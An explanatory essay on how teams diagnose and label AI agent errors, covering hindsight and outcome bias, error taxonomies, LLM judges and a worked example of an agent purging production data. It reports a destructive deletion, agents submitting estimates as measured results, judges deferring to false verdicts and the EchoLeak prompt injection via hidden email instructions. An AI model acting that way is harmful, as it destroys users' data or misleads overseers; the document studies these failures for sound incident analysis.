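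For an agent, a team can show the log up to the disputed step to other models and to engineers who do the same work. If most of them also open the production connection first and explain that they want to check it, the step was probably normal practice. Copies of the same model are less useful because they may share whatever flaw the team is investigating. Even a good panel can establish only that the step was reasonable, since the agent may have taken it for some other reason or for no reason.

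### An error as the start of an inquiry

Some of the critics' statements imply that error labels are useless. Woods and colleagues write that for investigators there is "no such thing as human error", and Dekker calls counting errors in a database ultimately meaningless. Elsewhere, the same writers make the milder claim that an error should start an investigation rather than conclude it.

The evidence supports the milder claim much better. The air traffic control study shows that observers can mistake competent work for error, which is a reason to check their labels, but some of the events they recorded may still have been errors. Woods and colleagues accept that some actions are clearly erroneous. There is also a practical reason to use a familiar word. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* suggests that it may have helped specialists explain their work to outsiders, although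 it can have unintended consequences for safety and justice.

More importantly, the critics need distinctions like Reason's to reach the diagnosis that they say "human error" doesn't provide. When workers keep confusing two switches, Woods and colleagues want the investigator to go further and ask whether the confusion was, for example, a slip or a mode error.

The label "slip" can be similarly useful for an agent's error if it leads to a further question. If the purging agent slipped, the team should find out what made the command differ from the plan. If it made a mistake, the team should find out where the false belief came from and who else would have formed it. If it committed a violation, the team should ask what made the forbidden route attractive.

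An incident form that accepts only the label would have the same fault Dekker finds in HFACS. The form could instead require the condition that made the error likely, such as an ambiguous connection name, and the error rate in reruns before and after the team changed that condition.

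## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgement of an agent's steps?

Investigators usually open a log because something has gone wrong, so they already know how the run ended. This knowledge can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads them to judge a decision by its result instead of by the information the agent had at the time.

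Suppose the purging agent used `default` without checking what it referred to, and the customer data was lost. A reviewer with hindsight bias will overestimate how clearly the log showed that `default` meant production. A reviewer with outcome bias might accept that the risk looked small, yet rate the decision lower than if the data had survived. Better information about the risk would correct the first reviewer's judgement but not the second's.

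### How predictable it seems afterwards

Baruch Fischhoff's original experiments on hindsight bias, published in 1975, were reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of real but unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

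Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. False endings also had this effect. Across all the events, reporting an ending raised its estimated probability in each of 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who thought the British had won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, a reviewer of the purge log who knows about the deletion could see a comment about a recent database migration as a warning, even though it was one line among thousands when the agent read it.

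Asking people to disregard the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, their answers still shifted by 9.2 points on average. When he asked them to guess the answers of students who had not known it, the shift was 8.7 points. Reviewers face a similar task when they ask what the agent should have expected.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the study and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants. After a 2025 attempt, researchers suggested that the original result has low replicability. Woods and colleagues cite demonstrations of hindsight bias with other material, including doctors' ratings of possible diagnoses. The evidence that the bias exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for Fischhoff's figures for its size.

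### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge it even when they know the risks. Twenty students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, although 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

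The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect the ratings, and seven said no. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had, on average, given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

In medical cases, people might suspect that the physician knew more than the description revealed, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the certain $200, they rated that decision at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

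In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people online and also found that outcomes affected how people judged the quality of a decision.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts who review work in their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended badly. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. According to Woods and colleagues, the reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the outcome was worse.

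Two agents might run the same deletion for the same reason, one at a company with a recent backup and the other at a company with none. Reviewers may call the first error a minor oversight and the second reckless. But the backup only limits the damage. It has no bearing on how careless the agent was, unless the agent knew about it when it ran the command.

### A mistake or a bad bet?

Reason's third question is whether the actions achieved the desired outcome, which allows outcome bias. By that test, the heart operation was probably a mistake when the man died but not when he lived. Defining a mistake as a plan that *could not* achieve the goal avoids the bias, because the operation could have succeeded and usually did.

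A low risk doesn't always make a decision sound, though. Suppose `default` leads to production on 3 of a company's 200 machines. An agent that assumes it leads to a test copy will be right 98.5% of the time. But if a one-second query would settle the question, skipping it is a bad decision, because it leaves a 1.5% chance of deleting live data. The reviewer should judge it a bad decision even on the 197 machines where no live data is deleted.

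Hindsight bias affects some classifications more than others. To identify a slip, a reviewer checks whether the command matches the agent's target, which doesn't depend on what happened to the data. Distinguishing a mistake from a violation is more prone to the bias because it depends on what the agent knew. If the log shows that the agent read a line about production sixty steps before the deletion, a reviewer who knows about the deletion may conclude that the agent must have understood the danger, and so classify an innocent mistake as a violation.

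### Looking for the error in failed runs

Teams often select only failed runs to diagnose, then search each one for the step that went wrong. This can lead them to suspect an ordinary step, because they don't check how often the same step appears in successful runs.

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 purges. In 600 of them, it skips the query that identifies the server, and in the other 400 it runs the query. Thirty purges delete the wrong data, and the agent skips the query in 18 of those. A reviewer who reads only the 30 failures will find the query missing in 60% of them and may call skipping it the mistake. But the failure rate is 18 / 600 = 3% without the query and 12 / 400 = 3% with it, so skipping it made no visible difference.

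If the query had been missing from 27 of the 30 failures, the failure rate would have been 27 / 600 = 4.5% without the query and 3 / 400 = 0.75% with it, so skipping it would look dangerous. But 573 of the 600 purges without the query would still have succeeded, and a team that read only failures would never have examined the decision to skip it in those runs. A team cannot tell from failed runs alone whether a step is more common in failures than in successes.

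Knowing the outcome can also distort automated diagnosis. UniACE gives its diagnosing model the error message and the grader's reasoning. These help the model find the fault, but they also give it an outcome to explain before it reads the first step.

### Language models that know the verdict

Language models have also shown hindsight effects. According to Nakayashiki's summary of earlier research, Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on judgements of legal responsibility with language models and found much larger hindsight effects than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgements shifted similarly when the models saw complete clinical timelines. Neither study examined agents' trajectories, and the models in the 2024 study are far less capable than those that now grade agents.

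*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to agent diagnosis. Its four LLM judges could read an agent's full trajectory, run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first decided on its own whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers then added a note claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict.

After reading the false note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct first verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one example, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows to a new database, but still marked the run as a failure after reading the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges reversed more correct verdicts after a false claim of failure than after a false claim of success.

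The judges often had the evidence they needed. In 67–75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. Both models were also more likely to change a correct verdict in runs where they investigated longer.

The experiment doesn't measure hindsight bias directly, because the note was false, whereas the reviewer of a real incident usually knows the true outcome. But if a false claim of failure can lead a judge to condemn work that succeeded, a true one could plausibly lead the judge to condemn a reasonable step in a run that failed.

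In a separate test, the judge marked which types of error appeared in a failed run. A note asserting that a type was present had much more effect than one asking the judge to check for it. A team should therefore ask its judge "Was any step unreasonable, given what the agent had read?" rather than "Which step was the mistake?", which assumes that there was one.

### Judges that see only the result

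Judging only the final result does not solve the problem, because some faults leave the result unchanged. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. In one kind of fault, the agent refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, then sends exactly the same reply as in the correct run.

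A judge with 14 billion parameters read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. Those figures suggest that it detected some of the faults, but it had flagged the original runs just as often. Mohammadi measures this with "paired discrimination":

share of faulty runs flagged − share of their fault-free originals flagged

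For these faults, the result was zero. When the same model could read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 fault-free runs.

A judge that saw only the reply could not detect a fault that left the reply unchanged, yet its detection rates looked respectable until Mohammadi compared them with successful runs. A judge that read the steps still missed some faults. When the reply contained an invented promise, such as a cancelled subscription that appeared nowhere in the run, it flagged only 9 of 50 cases.

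### A lesson from bad luck

An agent that writes lessons from its own runs also knows the outcome when it judges its steps. In Nakayashiki's October 2026 experiment, a lesson written after a chance failure led some models to choose a less reliable tool. The size of the effect depended on the model and on the instructions for writing the lesson.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. The better of the two tools had succeeded in 80–93% of its recent runs and the worse one in 50–70%. The fresh session that chose the next tool could see the lesson, the result of the previous run and the records of both tools' recent runs.

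The instructions for writing the lesson came from ReasoningBank, a system that lets agents store lessons from past runs. It has separate instructions for successes and failures. Under the failure instructions, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent that failure. This wording presupposes that something about the run needs to change.

Nakayashiki compared this wording with a single instruction for both outcomes, and with a version that added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. Six of the 11 models met the study's criteria for carrying the bad luck into the next decision. The table shows how often those six, and all 11 together, chose the worse tool:

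| Model | Lesson from the failure (%) | Lesson judged by prior knowledge (%) | Same instruction for both outcomes (%) | Irrelevant note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
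| All 11 models | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Three of the other models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never chose the worse tool after reading a lesson from the failure. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance".

Telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the overall rate only from 11.6% to 7.5%. Fischhoff's students likewise only partly managed to ignore the endings they had read. Using the same instruction for both outcomes reduced the overall rate more, but it also gave the writer the option of changing nothing, so the study cannot show which change helped. Neither approach reduced the rate much for Mistral Large 4.

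The lesson had its effect only when the session also learned that the previous run had failed. When the session read the same lesson but learned that the previous run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. Lucky successes also had little effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, sessions chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson drawn from that success and 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

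Some of the lessons were reasonable advice. In one case, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should try the other tool in the same run. The fresh session then used the worse tool first in the *next* run. In Reason's terms, this resembles the mistake of misapplying a good rule. The experiment doesn't show how often this happened, or how often the lesson wrongly blamed the original choice.

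### When one failure is good evidence

It can be right to change course after a failure, even if the original decision was sound. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing cards from a deck. You learn something about the deck from each draw if you don't know how many of the cards are red, but not if you know it is an ordinary deck and you put each card back.

In one sample log from Nakayashiki's study, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse tool in 145 of 240 (60.4%). If failures are independent, one more failure lowers the better tool's success rate only to 83.8% (202 of 241), so the agent should use it again.

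But failures sometimes persist. A server that is temporarily unavailable now may still be unavailable in an hour. Let *q* be the probability that the cause of the failure is still present and will make the better tool fail again. Its chance of success in the next run is then about:

(1 − *q*) × 84.2%

This falls below the worse tool's 60.4% once *q* exceeds about 28%. So an agent with good reason to suspect a lasting fault should switch tools, even though its predecessor chose correctly.

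In the half of the study's logs that included a statement that failures were independent, the lesson increased the use of the worse tool by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the increase was about 18 points. Nakayashiki counts only the choices in the first half as clear errors. But there was no strong reason to suspect a lasting fault in the other half, since every log listed both tools as operational that day. The lesson changed the agent's choice although it added no evidence about the tools. In sessions with an irrelevant note instead, the agent also had information about the failure but almost always stayed with the better tool.

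A reviewer can also use the outcome to infer what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer knows little else, because the person may have had warnings that the reviewer hasn't seen. This applies less to agents with complete logs, since the reviewer can read everything the agent read.

### Labelling a step without the outcome

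Woods and colleagues report that warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. Asking them to explain how each possible outcome could have happened has worked better. Hiding the outcome is simpler, because reviewers then don't have to ignore it. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends hiding the outcome when classifying diagnostic errors.

A team can easily hide the outcome of an agent's run from the labeller by cutting the log, ideally after the disputed command but before its result. If the log ends before the command, the labeller can't compare the command with the agent's target and so can't identify a slip. The team should also withhold the agent's later apology and any incident report.

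A human colleague may already have heard about the deletion, but a fresh session of a language model has no information about it unless the team mentions it in the prompt. Language models are therefore well suited to this task, although they may have other weaknesses as judges.

Cutting the log before the outcome does little to hide it if every extract comes from a failed run, because the labeller will know that something is about to go wrong. The last command shown is also a clue, since the team probably ended the extract there because damage followed. The team can avoid this by mixing in extracts from successful runs that end with similar commands and extracts from failed runs that end at harmless steps.

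Labelling successful runs also shows how many false alarms a judge raises. Mohammadi's judge flagged none of the 100 fault-free runs when it could read the steps, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that upper rate, if 5% of 10,000 real runs contained a fault, the judge might correctly flag about 430 runs and wrongly flag about 340, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

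A labeller cannot classify some errors without later information. The log up to the command may show that the agent believed `default` was a test copy, but not that this belief was false. The labeller can therefore work in two stages. Before seeing the result, they record what the agent seemed to be trying to do, what it had read about the connection, and whether the command was reasonable on that basis. After seeing the result, they record whether the belief was true. If the belief was false but the agent acted reasonably, the team should correct the documentation rather than the agent's judgement.

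The labeller may also want to revise the first label after seeing the result. Sometimes they should, because the result can draw attention to a line they overlooked. Brown and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added an instruction not to trust earlier verdicts. With the instruction, false notes reversed 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but notes also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. A reasonable compromise is to keep the first label and allow a change only if the labeller can point to something the agent had read before it ran the command.

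A team can test whether outcome bias remains by copying the design of Caplan and colleagues, giving two fresh sessions of the same judge logs that are identical except for the ending. In one log, the company restores the data from a backup within an hour, and in the other the data are lost for good. If the agent had no information about backups, the ending is not evidence about its decision. Any consistent difference in how the judge labels the command over many such pairs is therefore outcome bias.

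## Can agent errors be classified without reference to intention?

A labeller who doesn't know how a run ended still has to judge what the agent was trying to do. In 1993 Erik Hollnagel, a critic of the label "human error", proposed that investigators postpone that judgement by recording the observable form of an erroneous action before inferring its cause. He called the form the phenotype and the cause the genotype, terms borrowed from biology.

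Investigators can classify an error without knowing what the actor intended. But they need some other standard for what the actor should have done, and the resulting labels are less useful for working out how to prevent the error.

### The form of an error

*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) lists Hollnagel's phenotypes. In the nine simple ones, a person starts an action too early or too late, finishes it too early or too late, omits it, repeats it, jumps ahead to a later action, jumps back to an earlier one, or performs an action that isn't in the plan. Eight complex phenotypes combine these, such as reversal, which is skipping an action and then jumping back to it. Hollnagel's later work also covers performing an action on the wrong object.

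Suppose the plan for the purge is to read the configuration, back up the table, delete the expired rows from staging and count what is left:

| What the log shows | Form |
|---|---|
| Read, delete, count | Omission |
| Read, back up, back up, delete, count | Repetition |
| Read, delete, back up, count | Reversal |
| Read, back up, delete from production, count | Wrong object |

A program could fill in the second column by comparing each log with the plan, but this comparison would not show why the backup is missing from the first log. The agent may have forgotten it (a lapse), believed that the deletion tool makes its own backup (a mistake), or skipped a backup that it knew the rules required (a violation).

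The same cause can also produce different forms of error. In Reason's account of slips, as Bolton summarises it, a person who checks their progress at the wrong moment may omit a step, repeat one or reverse two.

Hollnagel saw a trade-off between precision and meaning. "Omission" is precise, because anyone with the plan and the log can detect one, but a team learns little from it. A team learns more from his more complex phenotype "capture", in which part of another action sequence appears in the wrong place, but the observer has to recognise several stray actions as one familiar routine. Norman's term "capture error" also attributes the error to habit.

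According to Bolton, the two approaches have suited different jobs. Engineers have used phenotypes in programs that monitor operators for errors and in simulations that generate errors to test a design. They have used Reason's categories to understand what causes errors and to design systems that avoid those causes.

### A model of the task

Errors can be classified by phenotype, or observable form, without knowing the actor's intention, but this still requires a plan to compare the actions against. For example, a step can be called omitted only if someone has specified that it belongs in the plan.

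Bolton takes the plan from task analysis, which engineers use to describe how people normally achieve a goal with a system. A task model breaks the goal into activities and the activities into actions, and gives the conditions under which each activity may start, repeat or finish. Bolton classifies an error by where the behaviour departs from the model and by what information the person failed to attend to at that point. He writes the conditions as true-or-false expressions, so each class of error has an exact definition.

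A small model of the purge might look like this:

- The goal is complete when staging contains no expired rows.
- The actions, in order, are to identify the server, back up the table and delete the rows.
- The deletion may start only if the server is the staging server and a backup exists.

When the agent deletes from production, it departs from the model at the start condition for the deletion, where it failed to use the server's identity. This description is more helpful than "wrong object" because it shows the team where to put a check.

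Making steps conditional also prevents some false alarms. The household agent that found two pillows on one armchair had no reason to search for the second. The missing search counts as an omission under a fixed list of steps, but not under a model that requires a search only when the pillow's location is unknown.

However, where a clear task model exists, Bolton presumes that operators have learned the task, so he concentrates on slips. An agent may never have seen the company's connections before. If one agent confuses two names it knows and another has never learned where `default` leads, only the first has slipped, even though both depart from the model at the same condition.

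Open-ended tasks rarely come with a model, since there may be many good ways to fix a bug or analyse a company. Teams have partial substitutes. A developer's instructions may prescribe a workflow, as they did for the coding agents that had to reproduce a bug before fixing it, or a benchmark may define an acceptable result. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026), which is built from professionals' real projects, gives a machining task a score of zero if the simulated cutting tool collides with something, however accurate the finished shape. Graders can use such a rule to identify bad work, but not to find the step that spoiled it.

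When an action is dangerous, a team can model only that step and leave the rest of the task unspecified. The start condition for the deletion applies no matter how the agent explores the database beforehand.

### What agent failure labels take for granted

Researchers have developed several sets of labels specifically for agents. Each mixes labels that a reader can take from the log with labels that require a view of what the agent knew, wanted or decided:

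| Source | Mostly readable from the log | Requires a reading of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Step repetition, conversation reset | Ignored another agent's input, information withholding |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Rate limits, authentication errors, timeouts | Tool selection error, misinterpreted tool output |
| Sun and colleagues | Output in the wrong format or place | Domain knowledge gap, wrong strategy |
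| *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* | Malformed tool call, no action taken | Failure to notice, misinterpretation, forgotten goal |

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 ways that systems of several agents fail. Cemri and colleagues developed the list, called MAST, with six expert annotators, using runs from seven systems on more than 200 tasks. A program can detect some failures, such as a repeated step, but it is much harder to establish that one agent "ignored" another. It may be clear from the log that a message arrived and that the next action didn't reflect it, but the agent could have overlooked the message, misunderstood it, or considered and rejected it. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar surface behaviour can have different root causes.

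Some names also imply an intention that their definitions don't require. "Information withholding" sounds deliberate, but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that investigate faults, defines it only as a failure to share relevant information.

The MAST label closest to a slip is "reasoning-action mismatch", which made up 13.2% of the failures. A reader can see the mismatch by comparing the agent's written reasoning with its action, but the mismatch is a slip only if that reasoning was guiding the agent.

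A label can also depend on whose goals count. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that some MAST modes change meaning when agents act for different parties and keep private information. For example, an agent that hides its customer's maximum budget from a seller's agent is withholding information, but doing so is part of its job.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labels 841 errors in 148 records of agents that searched for information or fixed software. Many of its labels for system errors correspond to standard codes that servers return, such as 404 for a missing resource, so annotators can apply them without inferring what the agent intended. Other labels do require such an inference. In one record, the agent wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. The annotators called this a "tool selection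 error", which the scheme classes as a fault in decision-making. But the agent had apparently chosen the right tool, so the error may have been a slip, or a mistake if the agent believed that printing the task would send it to the search agent.

### Approach and execution

The labels in *Agents' Last Exam* look most like Reason's. In an "approach" failure, the agent understood the field but chose the wrong plan, and in an "execution" failure, it carried out a sound plan badly. Sun and colleagues attribute 47% of the classifiable failures of Claude Code running Opus 4.7 to approach, 22% to execution and 31% to "understanding", which covers missing knowledge and invented information.

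The 22% does not estimate how often the agent slipped. It includes bugs in code, but a bug is a mistake if the agent wrote exactly the code it intended and was wrong about what a function does. It also includes failures in operating graphical software (4%), although the definitions put these under a separate heading for external problems unrelated to the agent's ability. Approach failures include breaking an explicit constraint, which could be a violation.

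The test for missing knowledge is whether an expert in the field would have avoided the error. An expert would also avoid many errors that an agent makes despite having the knowledge, so the test doesn't establish what the agent knew.

One of the benchmark's examples describes an error that can be classified in several ways. The agent had to simulate how plastic fills a mould and report pressures, forces and times from the finished simulation. It set up the software correctly, but some of the figures it submitted were estimates. That could count as inventing data (understanding), abandoning the job early (approach) or a faulty last step (execution). If the agent knew that estimates were unacceptable, submitting them was also a violation.

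Sun and colleagues attribute only 25% of failures to gaps in domain knowledge. They still conclude that a lack of domain knowledge is the main obstacle, because understanding and approach failures together make up roughly three quarters of the total. Their definitions don't support this conclusion, since they define approach failures as cases in which the agent understood the domain.

Their procedure did start with a good idea, though, which was to have a language model write a report on each failed run, citing a file for every claim and separating confirmed errors from inferred causes. GPT-4o then reduced each report to a category, which removed that separation. To limit costs, they gave the first model a log of the agent's interactions and did not let it read the full transcript, which might have contained more evidence of what the agent had planned.

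### Four functions and the records they require

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts an agent's cognitive errors by the function that failed. In an observation error, the agent doesn't detect an input or pay it enough attention. In an understanding error, it misses what the input means for the task. In a decision-making error, it chooses badly among possible actions, and in an action execution error, it carries out the actions improperly.

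The paper's example is a coding assistant adding payments to a web application. The assistant might overlook an existing part of the program, fail to realise that subscriptions require repeated billing, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out the error-handling code. These errors illustrate the four functions in order.

This scheme requires evidence of what the agent took in and decided, though it doesn't require a human-like mind. The missing error handling is an execution failure only if the agent had planned to include it, and a decision-making failure if the agent had decided that the application didn't need it. Telling these two failures apart is therefore the same problem as telling a slip from a mistake.

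The same problem arises in telling mistakes from violations, as a real case shows. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Public information doesn't show which happened.

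The paper therefore lists records that developers and the companies deploying agents should keep for investigators:

- the inputs and outputs of the model and of the program around it, including the reasoning, with timestamps
- the exact version of the system, its settings, and a history of changes to it
- for each tool, what the agent did with it, what it returned, how the agent got access, and its state before, during and after use

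In the purge, the tool's state is the easiest of these to lose. If an engineer points `default` at a different server the next morning, there may be no way to prove which server it pointed to when the agent used it. Logs can also expire. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

The list also includes a description of what the agent was "likely trying to achieve" with its tool calls. This description is an inference, so a team should store it separately from the calls.

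### How far annotators agree

Annotators can learn to apply these labels consistently. For MAST, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 after the definitions were revised over three rounds of five records each. An LLM judge agreed with the experts at 0.77, and a test on systems not used to develop MAST gave 0.79. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) later reported 87.5% exact agreement on the main MAST label, but it labeled only failed runs, so hindsight could have influenced every label.

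The figures for TRAIL measure something weaker than independent agreement, because reviewers checked existing labels and may have accepted some they would probably not have chosen themselves. They changed labels in 5.63% of the recorded operations for software tasks and 5.31% for information searches. Only 575 of the 1,987 operations (29%) contained an error. If reviewers changed labels in 5.5% of all operations, and all of those contained errors, they would have revised about 19% of the operations with errors.

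Sun and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators for their three categories. Different judges may also give different results. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three models were given the same answers and definitions of failure, but their labels still differed for the finer categories.

### Finding the faulty step

Locating an error is harder than labelling a whole run. In 2025, the best model on the TRAIL benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% for identifying both the location and category of errors in information searches, and 5% in software tasks.

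More recent results are better but still low. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, built a tool called AgentScope, which first records the purpose, reasoning and action of each step in a structured form. It then checks the steps for ten kinds of failure and selects the one that best explains the bad outcome. The table shows how often it found the exact step when it didn't have the correct solution to the task, compared with a GPT-4o judge that read each run in one go:

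| Runs | One-pass judge, GPT-4o (%) | AgentScope, GPT-4o (%) | AgentScope, GPT-5.1 (%) | AgentScope, DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 303 with deliberately inserted faults | 2.1 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 126 from automatically generated agent systems | 16.7 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 36.5 |
| 58 from hand-built agent systems | 5.2 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

On the runs with inserted faults, AgentScope identified the type of failure in 42–46% of cases, compared with 18–21% for a one-pass judge. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But GPT-5.1 was no more accurate overall than the older GPT-4o, which suggests that using a more capable model isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy.

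Some of the apparent errors come from a disagreement about what to look for. In the second and third sets, annotators generally marked the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the decisive one. Suppose the purging agent assumes at step 12 that `default` is a test copy and runs the deletion at step 33. An annotator looking for the first mistake will choose step 12, and one looking for the decisive error may choose step 33, though both have read the log correctly. Which error is decisive also depends on the outcome, so an annotator who doesn't know the outcome can't identify it.

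AgentScope's "action mismatch" label should identify actions that contradict the agent's reasoning. But AgentScope also prompts its judge to assess whether the action advances the task. An agent might wrongly believe that `default` is the test copy, say it will use `default`, and do so. It has acted as it intended, but its command doesn't advance the task, so the judge could report a mismatch and make a mistake look like a slip.

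### Agreement is not accuracy

Like coders who read the same accident report, annotators who read the same log can agree on the wrong cause.

Suppose two annotators read the logs of 100 deletions through `default`. Both call an error a mistake if the agent wrote that `default` was a test copy, which it did in 50 cases, and a slip otherwise. They agree every time, so kappa is 1. But if habit caused half the errors in each group and a false belief caused the other half, the annotators have identified the cause correctly in only 50 cases, which is no better than chance.

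In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) grouped the failure categories from 27 papers and found that separate teams had often arrived at similar distinctions. They regard this as better evidence of validity than agreement within one team. The overlap is good evidence that certain forms of failure recur, but weaker evidence about their causes, since the teams mostly read the same kind of record and some drew on each other's work. Bi and colleagues, for example, used MAST in developing their own list.

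Inserting faults deliberately gives researchers a correct answer to check against, which agreement can't provide. Bi and colleagues took successful runs and introduced a fault of a known type into each. But if a researcher edits a command so that it contradicts the agent's reasoning, the log has the form of a slip even though the researcher caused the error. Finding such edits shows that a tool can recognise the form of a slip. To test whether it can recognise a cause, researchers would have to plant the cause, for instance by adding a false comment about `default` to the configuration file and letting the agent act on it.

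### The purge in two layers

Suppose the team investigating the purge has a complete log. The engineer asked the agent to delete expired rows from staging. At step 4, the agent opened a configuration file that lists both connections but doesn't specify which database `default` connects to. It then ran twenty queries on `default`. At step 25, it wrote that `default` was the local test copy, and at step 26 it ran `purge-expired --db default`.

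The team first records the form:

| Observed form | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object: the agent deleted rows through `default`, which led to production | The engineer's request, the command at step 26 and a copy of the connection settings from that day | High |
| Omission: the agent did not identify the server before deleting | The list of tool calls, compared with the company's deletion procedure | High, if the log is complete |

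Each entry depends on a standard the team can cite. The first uses the engineer's request and the second the company's procedure. If the company had no such procedure, the team could record that the agent made no query, but not that it omitted one.

The second layer contains the possible causes:

| Inferred cause | Evidence for | Evidence against | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: it believed `default` led to a test copy | It wrote this just before the command | The sentence may not have guided the command | Moderate |
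| Slip: habit overrode a plan to use `staging` | Twenty earlier queries on `default` | Its last stated target was `default` | Low |
| Violation: it knew that `default` was production and that the rules forbade the deletion | None in the log, but reasoning can leave out what a model knows | Nothing it had read identified `default` as production | Low |
| Lapse: it forgot to switch connections | None | It had never noted that it needed to switch | Very low |

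The team can be more confident in the first table than in the second. For example, it can be certain that the agent used the wrong connection but only moderately confident that a false belief was the reason. If the team then reruns the agent with a note about where `default` leads, the result may change the second table but won't change the first.

The team can also act on the first table straight away, by blocking the deletion tool until the agent has identified the server. If another agent later deletes from the wrong database, a search for "wrong object" will find both incidents, even if the team has attributed them to different causes.
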